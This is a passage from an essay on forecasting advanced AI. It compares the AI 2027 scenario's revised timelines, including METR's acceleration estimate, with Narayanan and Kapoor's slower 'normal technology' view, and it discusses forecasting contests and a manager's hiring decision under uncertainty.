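The authors added a note in November 2025 "to prevent misunderstandings" about the date. They had thought 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. Someone could give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, more than any other year, and still think a later date more likely than not. A reader who digitizes would treat 2027 as the forecast and ignore the chance of a later date.

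The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has revised its dates several times since. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the forecasts had shortened only slightly, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

A much larger change came in November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (They probably calculated this as 2 to the power 0.8, which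 is about 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4 per cent even in the most aggressive version of their model.

All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The 2025 scenario was explicitly not a recommendation, but the November update calls for pausing or substantially slowing frontier development, ideally across the whole industry and then by international agreement.

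To get new dates, Lifland and colleagues kept the runs of their existing model that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027. In Friston's terms, this changes the likely values of the parameters but leaves the model's structure alone. Lifland and colleagues also asked why the model had given that figure only a 4 per cent chance and considered changes to its structure, but reached no firm conclusion. The model may be sound, since events with a 4 per cent chance do happen. Simpler extrapolations, which do not depend on the full model, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

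These probabilities apply only to milestones, not to the theft of the American model or to either ending. A long chain of events is less likely than any single event in it. If each of four steps has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four happen is only 41 per cent.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to bring change more slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on his work with Kapoor, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the two explain that a new capability takes time to affect the economy because companies have to turn it into products, organisations have to change how they work, and everyone has to deal with regulation. They mainly compare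 AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took time to spread.

They recommend that governments encourage the spread of AI and invest in *resilience*, meaning many defences throughout society. They think a strategy of keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint.

The two accounts disagree less directly than their dates suggest, because AI could double the speed of research inside one company while hospitals were still rewriting their procedures. They disagree more sharply over whether research can accelerate so much without a matching increase in computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that it can, because about half of AI's growth since 2020 came from using computers more efficiently. If efficiency improved ten times faster and the supply of computers stopped growing, overall progress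 would still be five times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0). This assumes that researchers can keep finding better methods without more computers to test them on.

Different evidence should therefore change each account. If later measurements found that AI was barely speeding up research, or that the acceleration had stalled for lack of computing power, the loop in *AI 2027* would look much weaker. If new capabilities changed work across many industries within a year or two, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow diffusion would be hard to defend. Their case for resilience would still stand, since they argue for it separately.

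History helps only if one knows which analogy to use. Shiller traces the fear that machines destroy jobs back to ancient times, but the age of the fear does not show whether AI is more like a power loom or an employee. If AI is like the loom, the fact that people kept finding new work is evidence for the slower account. But the loom is a poor guide if AI is more like an employee, because a loom could not design a better loom.

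### Questions with scores

Forecasters can test themselves much faster on short-range questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, effectively a tie (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual program. A team of all 274 programs lost to the professionals by about 12 points.

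A contest like this shows that people and programs can give probabilities for real events and be scored on them, which counts against any suggestion that probabilities are useless outside games of chance. But whoever writes the question has already chosen the event, the deadline and the list of possible answers, and Greco and his opponents both find it hard to explain how people make those choices. The scores also don't show how the forecasters reached their numbers. A professional may well imagine a story first and then decide how much to trust it.

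The skill may not carry over to forecasts of superintelligence, where nobody has a track record. Forecasters can partly make up for this by deriving short-range predictions from a long-range story. The AI Futures Project's figure of less than 4 per cent was one such prediction, and within three months it gave the project a reason to look for faults in its model.

### Constructive doubt

In *Selecting futures*, Fenton-O'Creevy and Tuckett recommend what they call constructive doubt for people who have to act before long-range forecasts are settled. They think any important plan made under radical uncertainty should arouse mixed feelings, so they suggest asking, "where is the ambivalence?" If nobody has any, the organisation may be trapped in a single story. Their other warning signs include a narrow range of sources, little thought about big surprises, and modelling done as a ritual to produce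 "a number".

They advise organisations to treat decisions as experiments and to decide in advance what feedback would test the main assumptions. They warn that a promised review can become a formality if nobody remembers the original doubts. As one example of a better arrangement, they cite a unit at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York whose job is to question the assumptions behind major policies, and which reports directly to the bank's president.

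The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Much of it comes from cases such as Nokia's decline in mobile phones, where people identified a lack of doubt only after the outcome was known. Fenton-O'Creevy and Tuckett also cite a study of investment-bank traders in which the high performers were more willing to tolerate doubt and mixed emotions. This tolerance may have improved their trading, but it may also have resulted from their success.

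Suppose an insurance company has to decide in December 2026 whether to hire its usual 20 graduates, who would become fully useful in early 2028. If AI has made them unnecessary by then, hiring them will have wasted £1 million. If it hasn't, going without them will cost £3 million in emergency recruitment. With p as the chance that they turn out to be unnecessary, the company should hire if

£1 million × p < £3 million × (1 − p),

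that is, if p is below 75 per cent. The whole of the AI Futures Project's range, 35 to 65 per cent, is below that, so a rough probability seems to be enough.

However, the range is for AI that can do *all* white-collar work. The graduates might become unnecessary well before that, if AI learns to handle insurance claims sooner, or still be needed well after it, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly companies reorganise. To turn the published figure into her own estimate, the manager needs an account of how AI would change her company's work, and the two forecasts suggest different accounts.

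Constructive doubt would not tell her which to believe, but she could hire the graduates and run a trial. One team would give its routine claims to an AI first, and she would record how often staff had to correct the results and how long the checking took. Before starting, she would write down what correction rate would persuade her to cut the next intake, and why she might be wrong. A colleague with no stake in the hiring plan could then take that rate and her reasons to the chief executive in June.
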